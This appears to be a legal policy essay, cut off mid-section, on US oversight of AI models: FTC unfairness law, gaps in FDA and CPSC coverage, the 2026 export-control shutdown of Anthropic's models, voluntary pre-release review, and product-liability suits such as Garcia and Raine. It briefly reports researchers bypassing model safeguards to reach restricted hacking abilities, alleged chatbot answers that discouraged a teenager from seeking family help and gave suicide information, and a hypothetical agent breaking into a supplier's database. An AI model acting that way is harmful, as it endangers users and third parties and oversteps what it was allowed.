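Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". This covers a chatbot subscription as readily as a physical product, and the product need not have a medical purpose. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum from about 2024, examines how far the FTC's power might extend.

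Deception is the simpler charge. The FTC must show that a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. If a developer advertises that doctors have verified its chatbot's answers and they haven't, the FTC can sue. A deception case is harder to bring against a developer that makes no claims about safety.

Unfairness does not depend on what the company said. Under the test that Congress wrote into the Act, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

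1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

LawAI suggests that the FTC could use this test against careless AI development, as it once did against careless data security. No statute set a general standard for protecting customers' data, so the FTC sued companies on the theory that poor security was itself unfair. Most settled and agreed to better practices and outside audits. In several cases the FTC also made companies delete models built with illegally collected data. The FTC could bring a similar series of lawsuits arguing that it is unfair to release a model without ordinary safety tests, and the cases would gradually establish which tests were ordinary.

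The theory has two weak points. First, a court would have to agree that a developer's failure to test was likely to injure consumers, and there are few accepted standards for judging that failure. Second, much of the harm would come from people who misuse the model, though the FTC has overcome this difficulty before. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld its case against Neovi, whose website let customers create and send cheques, because the company kept the service running after learning that fraudsters were drawing on strangers' accounts.

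The current FTC is reluctant to bring such cases against AI developers. In 2024 the agency barred Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, from offering a tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, it set that order aside, reasoning that a company should not be liable merely because someone might misuse its product. The same month, Trump's order on state AI laws gave the FTC a part in limiting state regulation by directing it to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs.

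The FTC has been more active on risks to children. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions, and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test for harm to children and teenagers before and after release. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to demand confidential information without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The FTC can learn from such an inquiry that a company tested badly, but it would still have to bring a case to make the company change anything.

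Section 5 covers likely injuries as well as actual ones, so the FTC can act before anyone is hurt. Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, count this as an advantage over private lawsuits, which require a concrete injury. In practice, the agency usually acts late. Developers do not have to notify it of a release, so it often learns of a problem from complaints or news reports. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, so a developer has less to lose by risking one. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2021 that the FTC could not use its main route to federal court to recover consumers' money. The agency could write a general rule on AI testing and fine companies that broke it, but it seldom writes such rules because Congress made the procedure very slow in 1975.

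Unfairness law is also poorly suited to the most serious dangers. LawAI cites commentators who call it an "awkward tool" for risks such as weapons development, and ranks the FTC's powers below the Defense Production Act and export controls as a means of overseeing frontier models. Under a 1980 FTC policy, emotional harm alone does not ordinarily count as substantial injury. Sharma and Rozenshtein write that agencies such as the FTC struggle to match technology companies' salaries and can change priorities with each administration.

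### One model in three products

Suppose three companies sell products that run on the same model. A user of each product is having a heart attack. Each describes a tight chest and an aching arm and asks whether to see a doctor. The model replies that the cause is probably a strained muscle and recommends rest.

One company sells the model to the public as a symptom checker that will "find out what's wrong", a diagnostic purpose that makes the product a device. The exclusion for decision support does not apply, because the user is a patient. The symptom checklists that the FDA leaves alone list possible conditions and say when to consult a doctor. This product gave a single explanation and told the patient to go to bed, which weakens any argument that it belongs with those checklists. Under the risk framework in the August paper, advice on whether to seek emergency care would rank high, since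 it directs the patient's actions and a mistake could be fatal.

If the FDA enforced the law, the company would have to register, run a quality system and obtain clearance or approval before selling the checker. Once the checker was on sale, the company would have to report the patient's injury, allow inspections and correct the product. Selling it only to doctors would not necessarily avoid these duties. The FDA does not extend the exclusion for decision-support software to urgent decisions, because the doctor has no time to check the software's reasoning.

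Another company puts the model in a talking bear. A child asks it about her grandfather's symptoms, and its answer leads to his injury. The toymaker had a laboratory test the bear and certified that it meets the toy standard, but the tests did not cover medical advice. The FDA has no obvious role because nobody sold the bear for diagnosis. Once the toymaker learns of the injury, it has to decide whether to report a hazard to the CPSC. The duty to report would be clear if the bear's battery had burned the child. The grandfather's injury is also physical, but it resulted from what the bear said, and the CPSC has indicated that it does not regulate content.

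The model's developer offers it directly as a general assistant, with a notice that it is no substitute for a doctor. No federal product safety statute required the developer to test the assistant before release, and none requires it to file a report now. The FDA would have to prove that, despite the notice, the developer intended the assistant for diagnosis. A CPSC case would probably fail because the assistant may not count as an "article" and the harm came from its words.

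That leaves the FTC. An untreated heart attack is a substantial injury, but the developer might argue that users could have avoided it by heeding the notice, and that the assistant's benefits to millions of other people outweigh the harm. The FTC would do better to challenge something narrower, such as the assistant's failure to send people with obvious emergency symptoms to a hospital. That failure would be cheap to fix and doesn't benefit consumers. Even then, a first case would probably result in an order about future conduct.

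The model gave the same wrong answer each time, but only the symptom checker clearly needed medical review before sale. The developer had no federal duty to tell the other two companies about the error, though its contracts might require it to.

### What the statutes do not supply

The table lists five protections that no federal product safety statute provides for a general-purpose model itself. The last one matters because several of the September 2026 incidents involved models that their developers were still testing.

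| Missing protection | Nearest existing power | Why it does not cover the model |
|---|---|---|
| A test before release | FDA review of devices, laboratory tests of toys, FAA certification of aircraft | The duty falls on whoever sells the device, toy or aircraft. A developer offering a model for general use has nothing to submit. |
| Incident reporting | Reports of injuries and defects to the FDA, CPSC and NHTSA | Makers report on their own regulated products. Reporting duties for frontier developers come from state law. |
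| A right of inspection | FDA and CPSC inspections of factories, and FTC demands for documents | No agency has a standing right to enter a developer's premises and test its models. |
| A recall power | Recalls of devices, consumer products and vehicles | A recall covers one product, and the same model can stay in every other. The FTC can seek a model's deletion, but only after proving or settling a case under consumer law. |
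| Cover for hazards from internal use | FTC cases over practices that injure consumers | Product duties mostly attach to goods that a company sells or intends to sell. A developer can run an unreleased model for its own research without triggering them. |

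## How the executive restricted models in 2026 without a product safety law

No federal product safety agency can recall a general-purpose model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department achieved much the same result using export control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals. In response, Anthropic switched off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide.

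### Powers that Congress wrote for other purposes

In its memorandum, LawAI looked for existing statutes that a president could use to track and license frontier models. It concluded that they could not support a full licensing system, but that several could support parts of one. Besides the FTC's powers, it thought the most promising were the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers and conditions on federal funding.

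The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for "national defense", a phrase that Congress has repeatedly broadened. The government can demand information from companies, make them put its contracts first, and allocate materials and facilities. In theory, LawAI suggested, it could reserve scarce chips for developers that met its safety conditions. LawAI thought this unlikely because no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the pandemic officials used the Act to increase production of masks and ventilators. The president can also approve voluntary agreements between companies, which gives them a defence against antitrust suits and could matter to developers that want to slow down together. In 2019 Congress renewed the Act only until September 2025, so most of these powers depend on a later extension.

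President Biden used the Defense Production Act to impose the closest the country has come to a federal reporting duty on frontier developers. Under Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, a company had to tell the Commerce Department if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

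Commerce began demanding reports by late January 2024. Opponents objected that the Act was meant to promote production, not restrict it. LawAI found that argument weak but thought the rule unusual. Commerce had mostly used the Act's information power for one-off industry surveys, most recently of AI in 1994, and was now asking for reports indefinitely. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before any court had ruled on the question.

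Export controls mattered most. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies need a licence to export, at least to some countries. Under the rules, showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for a named item. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new rule. In August 2022, for example, BIS used one to stop the chipmaker Nvidia from selling certain chips to China and Russia without a licence.

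The export rules generally exempt software that anyone can freely obtain. This exemption helps BIS avoid First Amendment challenges, since courts in the 1990s struck down export rules that barred people from publishing encryption software. LawAI thought the government would have a better case for restricting model weights, because weights control what a computer does and people cannot read them.

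The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president prohibit transactions involving foreign countries or nationals after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. LawAI suggested that the government could use it to make developers pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions overseas. But IEEPA exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights count.

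The government can also attach conditions to its own contracts. Courts require only a reasonably close connection between the condition and efficient procurement, so LawAI expected courts to uphold a safety condition on AI contracts. A clause could prohibit a supplier from publishing any powerful model that had not passed a review. A developer could avoid the clause by giving up federal business, unless the government also told its other contractors not to deal with that developer.

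### The voluntary review

Trump used none of these powers to compel developers when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process. The National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified tests of how well models could attack computer systems, and its director would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether an unfinished model qualified. If it did, the developer could use the 30-day early-access arrangement and help officials choose the trusted partners who would receive the model next. The aim was to give organisations such as critical infrastructure operators time to strengthen their defences.

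The tests measure only hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous solely for its knowledge of biology would not qualify. Because the threshold is classified, developers cannot tell from public documents whether a model crosses it.

The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to the section on frontier models, and in a later clause Trump preserved whatever authority other laws give federal departments. Officials therefore could not use the order as grounds for demanding a licence, but they could look for grounds in other laws. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) observed that the order was voluntary in form but still set up a substantial process for examining models before release. Ten days after Trump signed the order, with that process still unfinished, the Commerce Department demanded a licence under export control law.

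### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic had warned earlier in 2026 that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. In June it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it presented as a safer version for the public. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that an American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards that gave users access to hacking abilities Anthropic had meant to restrict. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

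On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed an is-informed letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. This included the company's foreign employees in the United States. Americans could still use the models under the letter, but Anthropic could not quickly separate its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that Commerce sent the letter. The letter was not public until Bloomberg published it four days later.

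Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular buyers in China. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, this letter was unprecedented in its breadth because it covered every foreign national and a product that had not been under any export restriction. Commerce had not publicly explained the threat or what Anthropic had to do about it.

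Commerce published nothing that would let outsiders judge whether the danger justified a shutdown. Anthropic called the weakness minor and said that other models shared it. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Stamos works for an AI security company and may not speak for the whole industry.

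On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain "trusted partners", American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5. It also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's. For a few days, the partners could use Mythos 5 while Fable, the less powerful and supposedly safer model, stayed unavailable to everyone. This makes some sense, because a power company with vetted staff poses less risk than the general public.

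Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and customers began to regain access to Fable the next day (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Bove (2026) described the outcome as "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

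### Customer-by-customer approval of GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted limits on its next model before releasing it. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, the company announced GPT-5.6 Sol and said the government had asked it to limit initial access to a small group. About 20 customers had access, and OpenAI did not name them.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. AsiaOne reports that the administration had to approve each customer, while OpenAI described the customers as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". If officials did approve each customer, they could veto individual sales, a power that even the FDA does not normally have over a new drug.

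OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. It accepted the limits as the best path to a wider release but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". According to Quartz (2026), the administration approved a general release, which OpenAI began on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

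### Did Anthropic export anything?

Whether the June letter is lawful depends on whether Anthropic exports a model when it lets a foreigner use it. Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

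The military intelligence rule is a poor basis for the letter. Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown thought there was public evidence of a risk involving foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

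It is also unclear whether the models legally count as "technology". Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. BIS had previously treated model weights as something it could control, but it had apparently never treated a model itself that way.

Even if the models do count as technology, Commerce still has to show an export. Sending an item out of the country counts, and so does releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. The law calls the second a "deemed export" and treats it as a shipment to that person's home country. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights probably receives the technology. An ordinary user of Fable receives the model's answers but not the weights or the code, because the model runs on Anthropic's computers.

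BIS's past statements support Anthropic's customers here. In 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as falling outside export controls, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the BIS website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not clearly have that power now.

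The government's best reply is based on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability this way, selling access amounts to handing over the technology slowly. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss this argument, because it has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities from its models.

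The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which people mostly can't read. An engineer can, with effort, work back from object code to something like the source. The regulations still exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export, so the possibility of laborious copying alone does not make something a release.

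That answer is good for foreigners in the United States but weaker for users abroad, because the exclusion covers only deemed exports. Commerce could also reply that distillation already happens on a large scale. But that would justify restricting customers who send suspicious volumes of questions, not requiring a licence for a foreign lawyer who asks a few questions a day.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has also suggested that an individual answer might be controlled technology if someone needed it to build a controlled item. The answer reaches the user, so Commerce would not have to argue over whether it was released. However, Lutnick named the models in the letter, not their outputs, and BIS could not know which answers would be a problem before users asked for them.

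Commerce would have been in a stronger position if it had already put models on its control list. The Biden administration wrote a rule for model weights in January 2025, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could still publish technical thresholds in a temporary category on the list, so that every developer would know what sort of model needs a licence. Emergency powers look like a weaker alternative. The Treasury has used IEEPA to restrict cloud services to Russia, but the law's exemption for informational materials might cover a chatbot, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

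No court has settled any of these questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to overturn the directive. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export control and emergency statutes. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access.

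Another letter might avoid court review in the same way. A restriction that lasts 18 days can end before a judge rules on it. The developer has the most to gain from suing, but it needs the same officials to let its model return. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to show that Commerce went beyond its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the decision was poorly reasoned.

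### A stop without a published standard

The government used a 2018 statute to get a frontier model off the market almost at once, which people who think existing law is enough can cite as evidence. But this worked partly by accident, because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality. If it had been able to, it could have kept selling both models to Americans, including American criminals, without fixing the reported weakness. Another developer could prepare for a similar restriction by checking customers' passports in advance.

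Export controls also do not cover some of the hazards that most worry supporters of approval. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, the exception for published software generally applies. And a company can test an unreleased model with American staff without exporting anything, even if the model then breaks into an American website.

The procedure was also unusual. At a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their agreement. Kessler denied that the letter was "based on a phone call" and said the government had assessed the risk itself. When members asked who had done the assessment, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce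 Department's testing centre, whose independence is open to question.

Anthropic had no hearing before the restriction took effect and no published standard to meet. The restriction ended sooner than the FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit would have required, but only because Commerce chose to end it.

Few critics wanted the government to have no such power. Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Lori Trahan objected that the administration was deciding company by company who could have the newest models. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained of major policies made through private letters. A Republican member, Keith Self, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler replied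 that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

That reply suggests why the government resorted to a letter. The administration had rejected an approval system but still wanted to stop a particular model. Just Security observed that if officials will not consider broader safety rules for AI, they may have no option but one-off private directives. Supporters of approval can fairly argue that the government already decides which models reach the public, and that a statute would at least make it explain how it decides. The Cato Institute opposes formal approval but considers informal approval worse.

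### The September accord

After the break-ins that developers disclosed over the summer, the administration turned to promises. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking into other systems.
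2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems it found.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The accord covers hazards that the June order left out, including biological risks and accidents during training. However, it gives the government no power to refuse a release, and the auditors report to the company's own board. The signatories accepted that putting the measures into law might eventually make sense.

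Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The accord depends on outside auditors, but Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models.

The accord had no dates at first. In early October Trump announced a task force, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported, and its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies have until 31 December to hire auditors, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Stan reports that minimum internal standards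 for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and that the companies will also "aim" to hold a board committee review by then. An auditor hired in December may therefore have few standards to audit against at first, and the company will write those standards itself.

### What a developer does now

By late 2026, a developer with a powerful new model faced an informal pre-release review. It could show the model to the government, let officials test it for up to 30 days, agree with them on a first group of trusted customers, and release it more widely once the officials were satisfied. No statute required any of this. But when Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler in July whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". After seeing Anthropic lose its two best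 products for 18 days, a developer may not feel free to decline.

Conner views this arrangement as de facto licensing. The clearest public evidence for that view is a single case, OpenAI's wait for approval of GPT-5.6. In form, the arrangement is closer to notification than to approval. But a chemical company that notifies the EPA knows what data to send, how long the review should take and what finding the agency has to make. An AI developer knows only the 30-day limit on early access, and even that limit did not bind Commerce in June.

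## Whether lawsuits can do the work of safety rules

An injured person can sue an AI developer now, without waiting for Congress or the Commerce Department to act. The main tool is product liability, which is mostly judge-made state law. In theory, it can make products safer without a regulator. A company that expects to pay for the injuries it causes will keep spending on safety until another dollar would save less than a dollar in damages. Because it knows its product well, it can also find the cheapest way to prevent harm. But this depends on victims being able to win their lawsuits and the company being able to pay them.

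### What an injured person must prove

People who sue over a dangerous design or a missing warning usually rely on the three claims below. They have to show that each part of a claim is more likely true than not.

| Claim | What the injured person must prove | How it might apply to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care, and this caused the injury. | The developer skipped a safety test that careful developers run. |
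| Design defect | In many states, a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. | The developer could have made the chatbot end conversations about self-harm. |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a risk, and an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. | The developer did not tell parents that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. |

A careful developer can defeat a negligence claim even if its product hurt someone. In principle, that care is no defence to a design defect claim, which concerns the product rather than the company's conduct. In practice the two claims overlap, because a jury deciding whether a better design was available is partly deciding whether the designers were careless.

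California, where several leading developers are based, has a rule that helps plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), an injured person can show that a product's design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as supporters of pre-market approval want, but only after someone has been hurt.

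Proposing an alternative design is much easier for a saw without a guard than for a language model. A plaintiff might point to a simple addition, such as a filter that stops certain conversations. But if the fault lies in the training, an expert would have to show that different training would have prevented the bad answer without making too many good answers worse. The expert would probably need the developer's internal records, which a court can order the developer to hand over if the case gets far enough.

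### *Garcia* and the definition of a product

The best-known ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Character.AI is an app where people chat with fictional characters generated by a language model. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the app's developer, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had become dependent on the app and died by suicide moments after exchanging messages with one of its characters.

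The developer asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that strict product liability covers tangible goods and the app is software, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. The law firm Winston & Strawn explains that she treated the app as a product where the alleged defect was in its design, but not where the complaint was about "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged design defects included the lack of age checks and of ways to report problems.

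Courts had made a similar distinction before. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which ones to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. But it accepted that aeronautical charts were products, and suggested that software might be a product too if it failed to produce the result it was designed for.

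Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* calls Conway's distinction between an app's defects and its expression "completely nonsensical", because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The criticism is overstated for age checks, which work the same way whatever the chatbot writes, but it is strong when a bad answer causes the injury. If a general-purpose model tells someone having a heart attack to rest, the answer is expression, but the developer's failure to train the model to recognise emergencies looks like a design defect. Conway's ruling doesn't make clear which description should apply.

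### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words. It relied on earlier cases, reported by Courthouse News, in which families blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. Conway replied that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech" (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*). She was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage", so she could have changed her mind after seeing more evidence.

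TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had urged the court to go further, arguing that a model's output should not count as speech because it has no human intent behind it. Goldman thinks strings of words are obviously speech, and the free-speech group FIRE calls Conway's analysis "cursory" in its piece *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

The critics are probably right that Conway's reasoning was thin, but some of the lawsuits could succeed even if a chatbot's output is speech. People can sue doctors and lawyers for careless advice, although that advice is speech, and the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising. A court could similarly protect a chatbot's fiction and political argument but still let a patient sue over a dangerous drug dose it recommended.

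Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 may also block some lawsuits, because it prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie on a forum, the victim generally has to sue the user rather than the forum. But the developer's own model generates a chatbot's answers, so the developer seems at least partly responsible for creating them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that such output might fall outside the protection, though his remark isn't binding. Developers can reply that the user's prompt and other people's writing shape the answer, an argument that is strongest when a chatbot merely repeats a web page.

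Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive too fast before a fatal crash. An appeals court let the case proceed because the parents were suing Snap as the filter's designer, and their claim did not depend on who had written any messages. Congress could also remove the protection. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reports that a draft bill Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment.

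### When somebody else acts in between

Even a plaintiff who overcomes these defences has to show that the defect caused the harm. With a general-purpose model, a user's decision usually comes between the model's answer and the injury.

*Raine v. OpenAI* illustrates the dispute over whether lawsuits can substitute for safety rules. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that he had come to confide in ChatGPT over several months, and that it discouraged him from telling his family and gave him information about suicide methods. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but no one stopped the conversations. They later also alleged that the company had deliberately weakened its safeguards before his death.

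In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had misused it in breach of OpenAI's terms. It also raised Section 230. No court had ruled on the merits by then. The misuse defence is difficult because manufacturers are generally responsible for foreseeable misuse, and a company that scans messages for signs of self-harm plainly foresees some of it.

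The causal link is weaker when the user hurts someone else. A woman has sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 Florida State University shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. By contrast, Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes an October 2026 suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. If she followed the schedule, her death involved no crime and no wish to die, so the causal chain would be shorter.

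Saved conversations help plaintiffs because they record the responses the user received and when. An attacker who downloads a model's weights, alters them and runs the altered model on a private computer may leave no such record. The victims might never learn which model the attacker used.

The harm can also come from a product that another company built on the developer's model. Garcia argued that Google was liable as the maker of a component, and Conway let that claim proceed. Goldman worries that the ruling could make any developer strictly liable for whatever other companies build on its model. But Garcia had alleged much more than the sale of a model, including that Google invented the underlying technology and substantially participated in putting it into the app. A developer that sells thousands of businesses the same access to its model would have a better defence, unless the model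 itself was defective.

### Settlements and changes to products

Garcia settled her case, so no jury decided whether the app caused her son's death and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive but don't have to follow it. Lawsuits over social media have often ended the same way. Claims Journal's *Google's YouTube Settles Case Over Social Media Harm to Children* (2026) reported in June that YouTube had settled one shortly before trial. Snap settled another during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Settlements compensate the families, who have good reason to accept them, but leave the law unclear for the next developer.

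Companies seem to respond to lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 that November. Legislators and the FTC were also pressing both companies at the time, so the changes can't be credited to the lawsuits alone. Plaintiffs have also continued to sue. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

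### Bills that would rewrite the rules

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) to settle some of these questions nationally. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court. Plaintiffs could claim careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. A developer would also be liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if it had taken all possible care.

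The bill's definition of design suits AI unusually well. It covers the choice of training data, testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer could not easily avoid liability by arguing that nobody programmed the dangerous behaviour. To prove careless design, a plaintiff would have to show that there was a reasonable alternative, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The bill applies neither this test nor any other to the strict liability claim, so courts would have to decide what makes a model defective.

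The bill would also stop companies from using their terms of service to waive users' rights. A company that uses or offers someone else's AI system would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It might also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

The bill's drafting has weaknesses. Its definition of an AI system would cover much ordinary software, and a startup would face the same rules as OpenAI. The bill doesn't mention Section 230. The senators say they are not targeting expressive speech, but defendants could still raise the First Amendment. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, which Barnes & Thornburg says could raise due process concerns.

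According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act draft, which would also set up government testing, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Suppose a business asks an AI agent to find the cheapest supplier, and the agent breaks into a supplier's database to compare prices. The supplier has no contract with the developer, and many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. A rule based on the agent's action could let the supplier recover damages without showing exactly which step in training went wrong.

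That rule fits the break-ins of 2026 better than the chatbot suicides, in which the person harmed was the user. It fits less well when a criminal orders the attack, because the user intended the result even though the developer did not. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act has a similar purpose. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

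The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a stricter bill for states to adopt. It would make developers of frontier models pay for catastrophic harm without proof of negligence or defect. Opponents say strict liability would discourage innovation. In a commentary on California's SB 1047, the Institute for Law & AI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This reply is incomplete, because developers collect only part of the benefit their models bring to others. If they must pay for all the harm, they may hold back a model that would do more good than harm.

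### A firm cannot pay more than it has

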